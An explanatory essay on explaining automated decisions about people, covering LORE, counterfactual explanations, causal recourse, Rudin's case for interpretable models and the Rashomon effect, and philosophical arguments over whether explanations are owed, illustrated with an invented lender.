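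LORE also makes up people similar to the applicant, but it uses a genetic algorithm. It starts from copies of her record, swaps values between pairs of records, changes some values at random, and keeps the records that score best for fitness. One run favours records that resemble hers and get the same decision, and another favours similar records that get the opposite decision. After ten generations, LORE has about a thousand made-up people clustered around the boundary between approval and refusal, where LIME's random sampling may leave gaps. It then trains a small decision tree on them.

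For the invented lender, the tree might first check whether the applicant has missed a payment, then whether her debt is above 8, then whether her income is below 50. Her path through the tree becomes the decision rule: if she has missed a payment, owes more than 8 and earns less than 50, refuse. LORE then looks for branches that end in approval and keeps those with the fewest conditions she fails. Three branches qualify here, and each needs one change: no missed payment, a debt of 8 or less, or an income of 50 or more.

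The rule is only local. Somebody with an income of 45, a debt of 9 and one missed payment fits it, but the lender's formula gives that person 66 and approves the loan. A decision tree of this kind divides the data into boxes, while the lender's real boundary slopes because extra income can make up for extra debt. On German credit data, Guidotti and colleagues found that LORE's tree agreed with the black box about the person in question 92.5% of the time, compared with 88% for a single tree that covered everyone.

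They illustrate the output with COMPAS data on defendants. The rule assigns high risk to a repeat offender who is African-American and no older than 39, and one of the counterfactual rules changes only the race, to Native American. Like Collier's test at St George's, that counterfactual is valuable evidence that race affects the output, though it is useless as advice. The same group also argues in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) that rules are easier to follow than LIME's weights. That sounds plausible, though they were recommending their own method.

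### Counterfactual explanations without a surrogate

Wachter and colleagues explain a decision without using the simple model. They change a few facts about the person, keep everything else the same and report which changes would have altered the score.

They take the idea from the philosophy of knowledge. Suppose someone believes a man is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. His star sign explains the belief, because they would not hold it otherwise, but it has nothing to do with whether he is trustworthy. Similarly, a counterfactual about a credit model states what the model's output depends on, and it can be true even if the model is wrong about who repays.

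To find one, a program searches for a made-up record x′ that gets the desired score y′ and is as close as possible to the applicant's record x. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalizes missing the target score, 60 here, and the second measures the distance from the real record. The program raises λ step by step, giving the penalty more weight, until the score is close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck, Wachter and colleagues repeat it from several random starting points, and they suggest that the different answers can serve as a varied set of explanations.

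Somebody has to decide how to measure distance, since a thousand euros of income and one missed payment have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a customer's value and the median, and then add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

A change to a feature counts as small if customers vary a lot on that feature. Adding up the absolute changes, rather than their squares, tends to produce answers that alter only one or two features.

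Suppose two lenders use the same scoring formula but have different customers. The typical deviation in customers' debt is 4 at both lenders, but in income it is 8 at lender A and 24 at lender B. Both lenders treat the missed payment as fixed, since it has already happened.

| Change that gets the applicant to 60 | Distance at lender A | Distance at lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt down to 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
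| Income up to 50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Debt down to 10 and income up to 40 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Lender A would tell her to pay off a little debt and earn a little more, while Lender B would tell her to raise her income by almost a third. Both lenders give her the same score, but their advice differs because their other customers have different incomes.

Wachter and colleagues use a small neural network to show how much the choice of distance measure matters. The network predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, and the researchers looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance and race limited to its two recorded values, the suggested change for one student was to raise a grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, far above any real grade. With the weighted measure, the suggested change for the same student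 was to raise an exam score from 18.3 to 34.9, with no change in grades.

For the black students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that race may still have affected a decision even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

The statement "You would have been approved with a debt of 8" serves all three of their aims of helping the applicant understand a decision, contest it and change the next one. They would also treat the statement as a promise, so that the lender has to approve her if she reaches the target, even if it has since changed its model. The EU's Court of Justice has since remarked that telling people how different data would have changed the result may be enough in some cases.

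### The biggest reason and the easiest change

The missed payment has the largest Shapley value, −14, and it is the one thing the applicant can't undo. Income has the smallest, −4, but raising it to 50 would be enough to get her the loan. The attribution doesn't show this, because it measures how far each feature sets her apart from the reference person, whose income is only 42. The counterfactual does, because it measures how far she is from the lender's threshold. A refused applicant who reads a list of attributions as a list of things to fix will therefore start with the wrong feature.

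American credit law, which has long required lenders to give reasons, is closer to attribution. A refusal notice states the principal reasons, usually no more than four. Barocas and colleagues explain that the official guidance suggests lenders identify these reasons by comparing the applicant with the average successful or near-threshold applicant, or with all applicants. The lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or too long. Although this gives the applicant little help with her next application, it tells her which factors the lender counted against her.

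A counterfactual can hide the role of traits a person can't change, because a search for the easiest change will avoid them. Barocas and colleagues worry that a decision that depended largely on race could come with advice about savings, leaving the applicant to believe that the outcome had been within her control. There is a good case for giving people both kinds of explanation, at least where discrimination is a concern.

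### Who chooses the counterfactual

The main objection to counterfactual explanations is that a single decision can have too many of them. The invented lender could truthfully tell the applicant to cut her debt, raise her income, or do some of each, and a real model with fifty features would offer far more options. Barocas and colleagues argue that picking one requires assumptions about the applicant's life that the lender is in no position to make.

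A lender may tell a rejected applicant what income he needs, but what he does to raise his income can change other features the model uses. He might ask for a raise, work longer hours or change jobs. If the model also uses length of employment, changing jobs would reset it, so he could reach the required income and still be refused. The explanation left out the feature he needed to keep the same. If he waits for a raise instead, his time in the job grows too, and he may need less extra income than the lender told him.

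The time and effort a change takes also differ between people. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either €5,000 more income or six more months in her job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she should wait. If she needs the money now and has a better offer, she should take it. Neither the statistical distance between the two changes nor the lender's data on other customers determines which is better for her. She may also have other reasons, such as wanting a job with better health insurance, that outweigh anything a lender could tell her about her credit.

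The model itself can make the advice unreliable. A lender may retrain it before the applicant reapplies. The model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, in which case someone who stays in a job much longer than advised can end up worse off.

The lender may also choose an explanation that serves its own interests. Loans come at different rates, so the lender has to decide which loan the counterfactual is about. It could truthfully explain how to qualify for an expensive loan without saying what a cheaper one would require. This seems the most serious part of the objection, because better statistics would not fix it.

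Wachter and colleagues had already conceded part of this, writing that the smallest change is not always the most helpful and recommending that people be given several varied counterfactuals. Some companies go further and let customers try out changes, as the American credit site Credit Karma does with its score simulator. But an outsider with enough answers could reconstruct the model, and one attraction of the approach was that it kept the model private. Lenders could instead learn more about applicants' health, family and plans, which would improve the advice but greatly reduce their privacy. Barocas and colleagues would at least make lenders disclose how they choose their explanations, and they suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

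### The reply from causal recourse

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) accept much of the criticism but think better modelling can answer part of it. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, they argue that a counterfactual tells people what would have to change for them to get a different decision, but not how to change it. They want the lender to recommend actions and work out how each one would affect all of the person's features.

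In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, which comes to $200,000. The usual methods would tell him to reach a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people in his position save 30% of their salary. Then the calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to him. 30% of his salary is $22,500, so he has $2,500 more than the rule predicts.
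2. Apply the action, for example a raise of $10,000.
3. Work out the consequences. His savings become 30% of $85,000 plus his extra $2,500, which is $28,000.

The total is now $225,000, and he qualifies with a raise of $10,000 instead of $25,000. The program searches for the set of actions that changes the decision with the least effort, accounting for such knock-on effects. If its causal model is right, following its advice never requires more effort than following a counterfactual directly.

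The same reasoning applies to the invented lender. If the applicant would put a quarter of any extra income towards her debt, she needs an income of 46 rather than 50, because her debt will then have fallen to 10, which removes the 8-point penalty. Knock-on effects can also make the advice fail. If the new job that pays 50 requires a car, and she borrows 5 to buy it, her score is 55 and the lender refuses her again.

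Karimi and colleagues also distinguish between features that people can't change directly and features that can't change at all, which earlier work had conflated. A credit score is the first kind, because it will change if something else does, such as salary. Race is the second kind. A method that treats both as unchangeable will miss useful advice about credit scores.

Karimi and colleagues tried the method on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the older approach's advice amounted to waiting six years. Their method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which by their measure took 42% less effort. For 50 people who were refused credit, the older advice required on average 39% more effort than theirs with one kind of model and 65% more with another. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers counted effort as the size of the change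 in each feature, used only four features, and assumed they knew which features affect which.

The guarantee requires a complete causal model with no hidden common causes, which lenders do not have. Wachter and colleagues had left causal models out because, they said, such models are very hard to build and even harder to explain to a layperson. Karimi and Valera soon worked on the problem with other colleagues in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), which replaces the known model with probabilities.

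Wachter and colleagues also had a better defence, which the causal critics mostly ignore. People can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and correcting one entry doesn't change the others. If the lender has entered the wrong debt for an applicant, correcting it doesn't change her income. Causal recourse therefore improves on plain counterfactuals for people who plan to change their circumstances, but hardly matters to people who think the lender has recorded those circumstances incorrectly. It also leaves the lender to decide which changes count as burdensome.

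### What people use now

All four methods date from 2016 to 2018 and are still standard. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), Katakam, who works at Credit Karma, names SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients as the most widely used attribution methods, and adds that people typically choose among them by convention rather than by measured faithfulness. Garouani and colleagues' 2025 review also treats LIME and SHAP as central examples. Integrated Gradients adds up how sensitive the model is to each feature along a path from a baseline to the person's record, so it needs more access to the model than LIME or SHAP.

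Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call counterfactuals the standard approach in the machine-learning literature to explaining a decision to the person it affects, and they find almost nothing else used for recourse. Freiesleben and colleagues describe recourse as a cornerstone of research on explanation, with newer work on whether the advice is robust, whether it is fair, and whether it leaks private data. These sources describe the research and developers' habits, but they don't establish how many lenders or employers send such explanations to the people they turn down.

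How to choose among counterfactuals is still an open problem. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) revisits how to fit advice to the individual. Huang and Grote would give the applicant some of the choice by letting her ask the model a limited number of her own what-if questions. She could then ask about a job she has been offered, and the limit would make it harder for anyone to copy the model.

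## The case for using only interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that when the stakes are high, organisations should build models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. Nature Machine Intelligence published the final version of her argument in 2019. She and her collaborators have since proposed a theory of why readable models should often be accurate enough.

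### Rudin's objections to explaining black boxes

Rudin first objects that a surrogate model that matched a black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary, while any other surrogate is wrong about somebody. She argues that people who can't tell when an explanation is wrong have no good reason to trust the explanation or the black box.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs without reflecting how the model produced them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

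This argument applies to surrogates, but not to a counterfactual that a program finds by querying the black box directly. "You would have been approved with a debt of 8" can be exactly true of the lender's model. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, accept that counterfactuals are truthful in this sense, though partial.

Rudin's case against counterfactuals depends on her second objection, that an explanation can leave out too much. She illustrates it with two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same. They show which pixels mattered but not what the network did with them.

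Secrecy and complexity also cause mistakes when people use a model. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also requires more than 130 entries per form. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of each other, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. For a model that needs only age, sex and the number of past offences, the figure is about 3%.

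Many researchers accept these drawbacks because they assume that complex models predict better. Rudin calls it a myth that they must, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful features. She criticizes a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units.

She also objects to comparing methods on a fixed dataset, because analysts who can read a model may spot errors in the data and correct them. When her team predicted electrical failures under New York's streets, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, while reading the models and reworking the data improved it significantly. Those records went back to the 1890s, though, so a bank with tidier data would presumably gain less.

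### The policy she proposes

Rudin suggests two possible legal rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require an organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule may be easier to enforce, since a regulator can check that a firm has published a figure more easily than it can prove that an equally good interpretable model exists. A firm could still put little effort into the interpretable model and report a poor result, but it would risk a competitor or academic publishing a better one.

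Rudin admits that the strict rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies away from useful work. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions, at least where outcomes are hard to predict and such models have done well on similar problems. The exceptions are models that are 100% accurate, tasks where nobody needs a reason, and cases where building an interpretable model is impractical.

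### How a program learns a short model

To learn a rule list, a program looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to cut the error by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. Suppose a list of three rules gets 34% of cases wrong and a list of four gets 33.5% wrong. Their totals are 0.37 and 0.375, so the program keeps the shorter list.

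CORELS, an algorithm that solves this problem exactly, produced the following list from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

1. a man aged 18 to 20, or otherwise
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, or otherwise
3. anyone with more than three past offences.

It predicts no arrest for everybody else. Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS.

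There are far too many possible lists to test one by one, so CORELS eliminates them in large groups. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.37, and the program is checking lists that start with a particular pair of rules. If that pair alone already misclassifies 36% of all cases, its total is at least 0.38. Later rules can't undo those mistakes and would only add to the penalty, so the program discards every list that starts with that pair. CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

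Methods for building sparse decision trees minimise the same kind of total, with a penalty for each leaf (endpoint). Older methods such as CART, from 1984, build a tree greedily, choosing the best single test at each step. This can fail when two features matter only in combination. For example, people with permanent jobs might repay long loans and default on short ones, while people with temporary jobs do the reverse. If all four combinations are equally common, neither job type nor loan length predicts repayment on its own, so a greedy method has no basis for choosing either as its first test. A method that compares whole trees will find the right one. Rudin and colleagues show a seven-leaf tree for credit records that such a method produced in 8.1 seconds.

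A scoring system is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, so people can apply it by hand. Rudin gives one for the risk of arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses one for being 40 or over. The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)). Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a risk of 73%. The same person would score 1 if released at 30, for a risk of 50%, and 0 if released at 41, for a risk of 27%.

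RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind this example, restricts each weight to a whole number from −10 to 10 and adds a penalty of λ for every nonzero weight. It measures error with the logistic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more than uncertain ones. Rudin says that fitting an ordinary model and then rounding its weights tends to be inaccurate.

Generalised additive models are more flexible. The model looks up a separate score for each feature and adds the scores together:

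total = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(missed payments) + …

Each f can be any curve, and the developer can plot it. In practice the curves are often step functions, as *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes, and a penalty on the number of steps keeps them simple. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model converts the total into a probability.

The invented lender's formula is almost an additive model. Income, debt and missed payments each contribute separately, but the extra 8-point deduction depends on debt and missed payments together, so no sum of single-feature curves can reproduce it. Adding terms for pairs of features, such as f(debt, missed payments), solves this. The developer can plot each pair's term as a heat map with one feature on each axis.

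Explainable boosting machines are additive models, usually with terms for some pairs of features, built from many small decision trees. The training program fits a tree using one feature, then fits another using the next feature to correct some of the remaining error, and cycles through the features thousands of times. Adding up all the trees for one feature gives that feature's curve. Boosted trees usually form a black box, but people can read these models because each tree uses only one feature or one pair.

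### Why an accurate simple model might exist

These algorithms can help only if accurate short models exist. The theory of why such models should exist starts with the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed in 2001 that many different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

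Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the average loss, or error, of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is the tolerance. If the best model gets 28% of cases wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that gets at most 29% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F.

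Similarly accurate models can rely on quite different features. Rudin and colleagues scrambled individual features in a set of credit records and measured how much worse several such models became. Scrambling one measure of how much credit people were using raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23% but made no difference to a two-layer additive model.

The simplest argument that a large set will contain a simple model resembles a lottery. Suppose that 1% of the models in a class are good, and that the simple models are a random sample of the class. The chance that 526 simple models include no good one is about 0.5%. But simple models aren't a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, so their main theorem uses distance instead of chance. It assumes that every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how far two models' outputs differ.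 The argument then runs:

1. Pick as many models from the Rashomon set as possible, all more than 2δ apart.
2. Each of them has a simple model within δ.
3. No two can share the same simple model, because they would then be at most 2δ apart.
4. If the loss changes smoothly from one model to the next, each simple model has nearly the same loss as its neighbour, so it is also in the set or only just outside it.

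A Rashomon set with room for four such models therefore comes with at least four simple ones, and a larger set comes with more.

The case for using only interpretable models depends heavily on the assumption that some simple model always closely approximates the black box. Semenova and colleagues list known results on how well one class of functions can approximate another. In one of them, a function built from N constant pieces, such as a decision tree, approximates a smooth function of d features with an error that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). With ten features, halving that error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many pieces. A tree that is guaranteed to be close to the black box could therefore be much too big to read, so the theorem makes short, accurate models plausible but doesn't guarantee them.

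Semenova and colleagues say most of the conditions are hard to verify in practice, and one of their theorems depends on the models' error on future cases, which nobody can observe. As an indirect test, they suggest that if very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large and it's worth searching for a simple model.

### The role of noise

Rashomon sets seem to be large for data about people in particular. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute this to noise, meaning that a person's features don't settle the outcome. Two borrowers with identical records can end up differently because one of them loses her job. Their explanation has four steps:

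1. Noise makes a model's measured error less reliable. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes, its error rises to 26%, and the variance of the error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Models therefore do worse on new cases than on the training data, because they have partly fitted flukes.
3. The analyst notices this when testing the model and switches to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to real datasets, the tree depth that tested best fell.
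4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models are good. The researchers found this pattern on 19 datasets. They also proved it for decision trees, assuming that every leaf of a good tree has a clear majority and that some features are nearly useless.

The distance argument then suggests that even simpler models may do as well.

The third step supplies much of the argument, because it shows how noise penalises complexity. But the gap in the second step shrinks as data accumulate. In the formula that Semenova and colleagues use, four times as many records roughly halve the part of the gap that noise causes. A bank with millions of customers therefore has less reason to simplify its model than a court with a few thousand cases. The researchers also concede that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. And the two arguments don't fully fit together, because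 most of the noise results use a loss that counts mistakes, while the distance argument requires one that changes smoothly.

The theory helps explain why imitating a black box can be harder than replacing it. A black box always gives the same output for the same record, so its outputs contain no noise, and a surrogate model built to imitate it has to reproduce every detail of its function. A model trained on real outcomes only has to be as complicated as those outcomes justify. Rudin and colleagues conclude that explaining a model that has already been chosen generally involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, even where predicting the real outcomes does not.

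### Rudin's current position

Breiman thought that accurate models generally had to be complex, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman's own discovery of the Rashomon effect undermines it, because where there are many good models, some are likely to be simple. She thinks he saw a conflict because the simple models he had in mind were linear models and CART trees. A linear model has to add the same amount of risk for every year of age, for example, while an additive model can let the risk fall and then level off. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that he saw no such conflict in his work, but Breiman considered credit scoring an exception.

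Rudin now limits her claim to noisy problems, where the outcome can't be predicted with certainty. She accepts that enormous neural networks dominate on problems without that uncertainty, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, and she includes computer vision and language in this group. This concession is bigger than it was in 2019, because more decisions about people now start from text. Predicting loan repayment or reoffending is clearly a noisy problem. Résumé screening is harder to classify. Nobody can be sure how a candidate will do in the job, but the evidence is free text, which a rule list can't use until someone has turned it into features.

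Rudin describes image-recognition networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. Researchers are also trying to build readability into language models during training, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

### Readable in principle, too intricate in practice

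Additive models are the most flexible of the readable types, but critics doubt that people can really read them. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that explainable boosting machines learn curves with so many sharp, irregular jumps that a practitioner can't check them against what is known about the subject. The standard software also includes five pairs of features for every feature by default, so a model with 20 features would have 20 curves and 100 maps of pairs.

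Koike responds by making the pieces simpler. His models add up a small number of maps, each with a single smooth peak or valley. In one that predicts who survived the Titanic, three maps give one passenger scores of 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding a constant of −0.010 brings the total to −1.92, which means about a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of that total comes from the map for age and class. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) presents another compact design, which has 14 to 28 times fewer fitted components than an explainable boosting machine but is somewhat less accurate on average.

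But additive models that use very few features can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups, as Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*. The additive models they trusted most were built from trees, as explainable boosting machines are, and so belong to the family that Koike finds unreadable.

Rudin also responds that the person affected may not have to read the whole model. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having four or more bad past accounts. Nobody could take in the full list, but a refused applicant only needs to see one condition she met, because that alone was enough for the refusal. This explanation is short and exactly true, but it doesn't tell her whether she meets other conditions, so she could fix the problem and be refused again.

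### Which of the good models to use

The Rashomon effect is a problem for readable models too. Chang and colleagues found that equally accurate additive models could contradict each other. If two features rise and fall together, a program can move part of one feature's effect into the other's curve while barely changing the predictions. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) therefore urges caution about calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* objects to post-hoc methods because even a perfect explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. The same objection applies to a rule list that a lender publishes, which accurately states how the lender decides but doesn't show that the data required those particular rules.

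Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. Her group has developed programs that list every good sparse tree for a dataset, and one list for the COMPAS data contains 1,365 trees. An analyst could search it for the fairest tree, and a regulator could use it to test a company's claim that no fairer model was available. But according to *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026), such methods for rule-based models tend to scale poorly as the tolerance and the number of possible rules grow.

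The lender also chooses which model to use, just as it chooses the counterfactuals. One good model would approve some applicants whom another would refuse, and a lender could pick whichever model suited its business. If the model is readable, outsiders can at least see what the lender picked.

### Bad features and unprepared readers

A short formula is no use if nobody understands its inputs. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a linear model with only a few terms, each computed by a neural network from the raw data. A reader can follow the arithmetic without knowing what the terms mean. Rudin's requirement that features be meaningful already excludes such models, but a company could still advertise one as interpretable.

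Features that people understand can also be unfair, as surnames and birthplaces were at St George's. Rudin claims only that people can detect and debate bias more easily in a readable model.

Sokol and Vogt add that a model may be readable only to people with the right training. They cite a study in which people looking at a decision tree tended to assume that the first test was the most important, which isn't necessarily so. They propose having a program extract a suitable explanation from the model, such as a counterfactual taken from two neighbouring leaves of a tree. This explanation is post-hoc in that it is produced afterwards, but it is faithful because it comes from the model itself. Interpretable models and post-hoc methods are therefore less opposed than Rudin's title suggests, and a lender could reasonably use both.

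### Trade secrets and gaming

Rudin considers lost profits the main obstacle to her proposal and thinks only policy can overcome it. A company can't easily charge for each prediction if customers can work it out on an index card. Companies that want to keep their models secret also have a reason to complicate them, because outsiders could reconstruct a simple one from its predictions. She says COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, with academics and charitable foundations doing some of the work. That seems realistic for courts and hospitals, which are often publicly funded, but it's less clear who would pay to replace a bank's own credit model.

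Instead of publishing its full list of conditions for refusing a loan, a lender might show each refused applicant only the one she met. She would get a true reason and the lender would keep most of the list private, but outsiders couldn't check the undisclosed conditions for bias.

Companies also argue that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a well-designed model rewards real improvement, so raising one's credit score should mean becoming a better risk. This works only if the model's features affect the outcome. In her 2025 paper, Rudin herself says that models of reoffending use features that merely correlate with it, and credit models may too. If people who have had the same phone number for years tend to repay, keeping an old number would raise an applicant's score without making her more likely to repay. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *The Double-Edged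 Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that changing a few entries in a record can change a short rule list's prediction.

They are more reassuring about the privacy of people in the training data, another motive for secrecy that Wachter and colleagues listed. A single small tree reveals little about the records used to train it, but publishing many good trees reveals more. A lender that opened its whole Rashomon set to inspection, as a regulator checking for fairer models might want, would therefore put its past customers' data at greater risk.

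## Whether people are owed an explanation at all

Wachter and Rudin disagree about how a lender should explain a refusal, but neither doubts that it should. Some philosophers do doubt this, arguing that accuracy matters more, that a lender can treat people properly without explaining its model, or that people demand explanations from machines that they would never get from a loan officer. Those who defend explanations also disagree about what they want explained. Some want to know how the model works, and others want to know why the refusal was acceptable.

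### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues for putting accuracy first in medicine, roughly as follows:

1. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works, so they learn more from careful testing than from theory.
2. Some black boxes diagnose or predict more accurately than models people can read.
3. If a hospital chooses the less accurate model, more patients will go undiagnosed or have tests they don't need.
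4. Hospitals should therefore demand evidence of accuracy, and should not demand explanations as a general rule.

The history of medicine supports the first step. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed this was false.

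London also discusses a case that other people use to argue for readable models. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, but a doctor who relied on the prediction to decide who needed care would have put them in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and adjust. London concludes that hospitals should use such a network only to predict who is likely to die under normal care, because its data can't support other uses. But somebody has to realise that the data don't show who needs care, and reading a model is one way to find out.

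The case for black boxes is weaker for loans than for medicine. A hospital can compare a diagnosis with what later happens to the patient. A lender can't easily measure how many of its refusals were mistakes, because it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway. Doctors and patients also want the same result, while a lender's accurate model mainly protects the lender. Even in medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, though not against every system that lacks an explanation. A program that refuses loans without human involvement is autonomous in this sense.

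### Reaching the same ends by other means

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She adds that people usually want it for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that treating it as the goal confuses one possible solution with the problem.

US regulators can check for signs of discrimination in hiring without reading the model. They use a rule of thumb that compares the rates at which an employer hires people from different groups. If it hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. That is below the regulators' threshold of 80%, so they have grounds to ask the employer to justify its method. Similarly, a loan applicant who wants to know whether the bank has recorded the wrong income only needs to see her file.

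Muralidharan and Savulescu also think there are better ways than algorithmic transparency to make decisions fair, make AI trustworthy, and help people plan around or contest decisions.

But comparing hiring rates can reveal a gap between groups without revealing its cause. It also can't help an applicant whom the lender refused because of a combination of facts that no group shares, and it doesn't tell her what to do next. Krishnan could reply that advice is another end, which the lender can serve directly by giving the applicant a counterfactual. But then Krishnan and Wachter would disagree about little more than whether to call the advice an explanation.

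### The double standard

Loan officers can be black boxes too. An officer may form an impression of an applicant within seconds and favour a well-dressed one without realising it. If asked for a reason, the officer will give one, but may have made it up after deciding. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) use such evidence to argue that people expect too much of machines. As an example, they cite a UK House of Lords committee that in 2018 opposed using AI for decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could explain them fully. The committee accepted that this might mean giving up some accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues object that human deciders can't meet this standard either, and that it could keep out systems that make better decisions.

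They suspect that people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are, and psychologists have since found some support for this. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Zerilli and colleagues think there should be some right to an explanation and dispute only its form. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations of behaviour that cite physics, a thing's design, or beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, nobody asks for a record of her brain states. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of automated decisions to resemble Mary's reason, so a lender might name the factors that mattered most or the changes that would have altered the result. SHAP values and counterfactuals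 are roughly of this kind.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the argument as two premises:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If it is, people are wrong to demand that it be more transparent.

This makes Zerilli and colleagues sound more hostile to transparency than they are, but it shows where the argument can be challenged. Hill disputes the inference that if humans and AI systems are equally transparent, they should be held to equal standards. Human minds are opaque in much the same way everywhere, so people know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems have different goals and training data, change quickly, and may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before.

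Hill may be right about that, but a program is also easier to experiment on. Nobody could have run Collier's St George's test on the selection panel. An unfamiliar bias in a program may therefore be easier to find than a familiar one in a committee, as long as outsiders can run the tests.

Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard. They start from a premise that Zerilli and colleagues accept, that important decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. Engineers can inspect and change a program's design much more easily than a brain, and they are responsible for the design they choose. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that machines should meet a higher standard by default, although a large enough loss of performance could override this.

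Their main example is the Lion Air crash of 2018, which killed 189 people. In the language of beliefs and desires, the aircraft's stability system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That description leaves out why the mistake was possible. The design relied heavily on one sensor, and the sensor failed.

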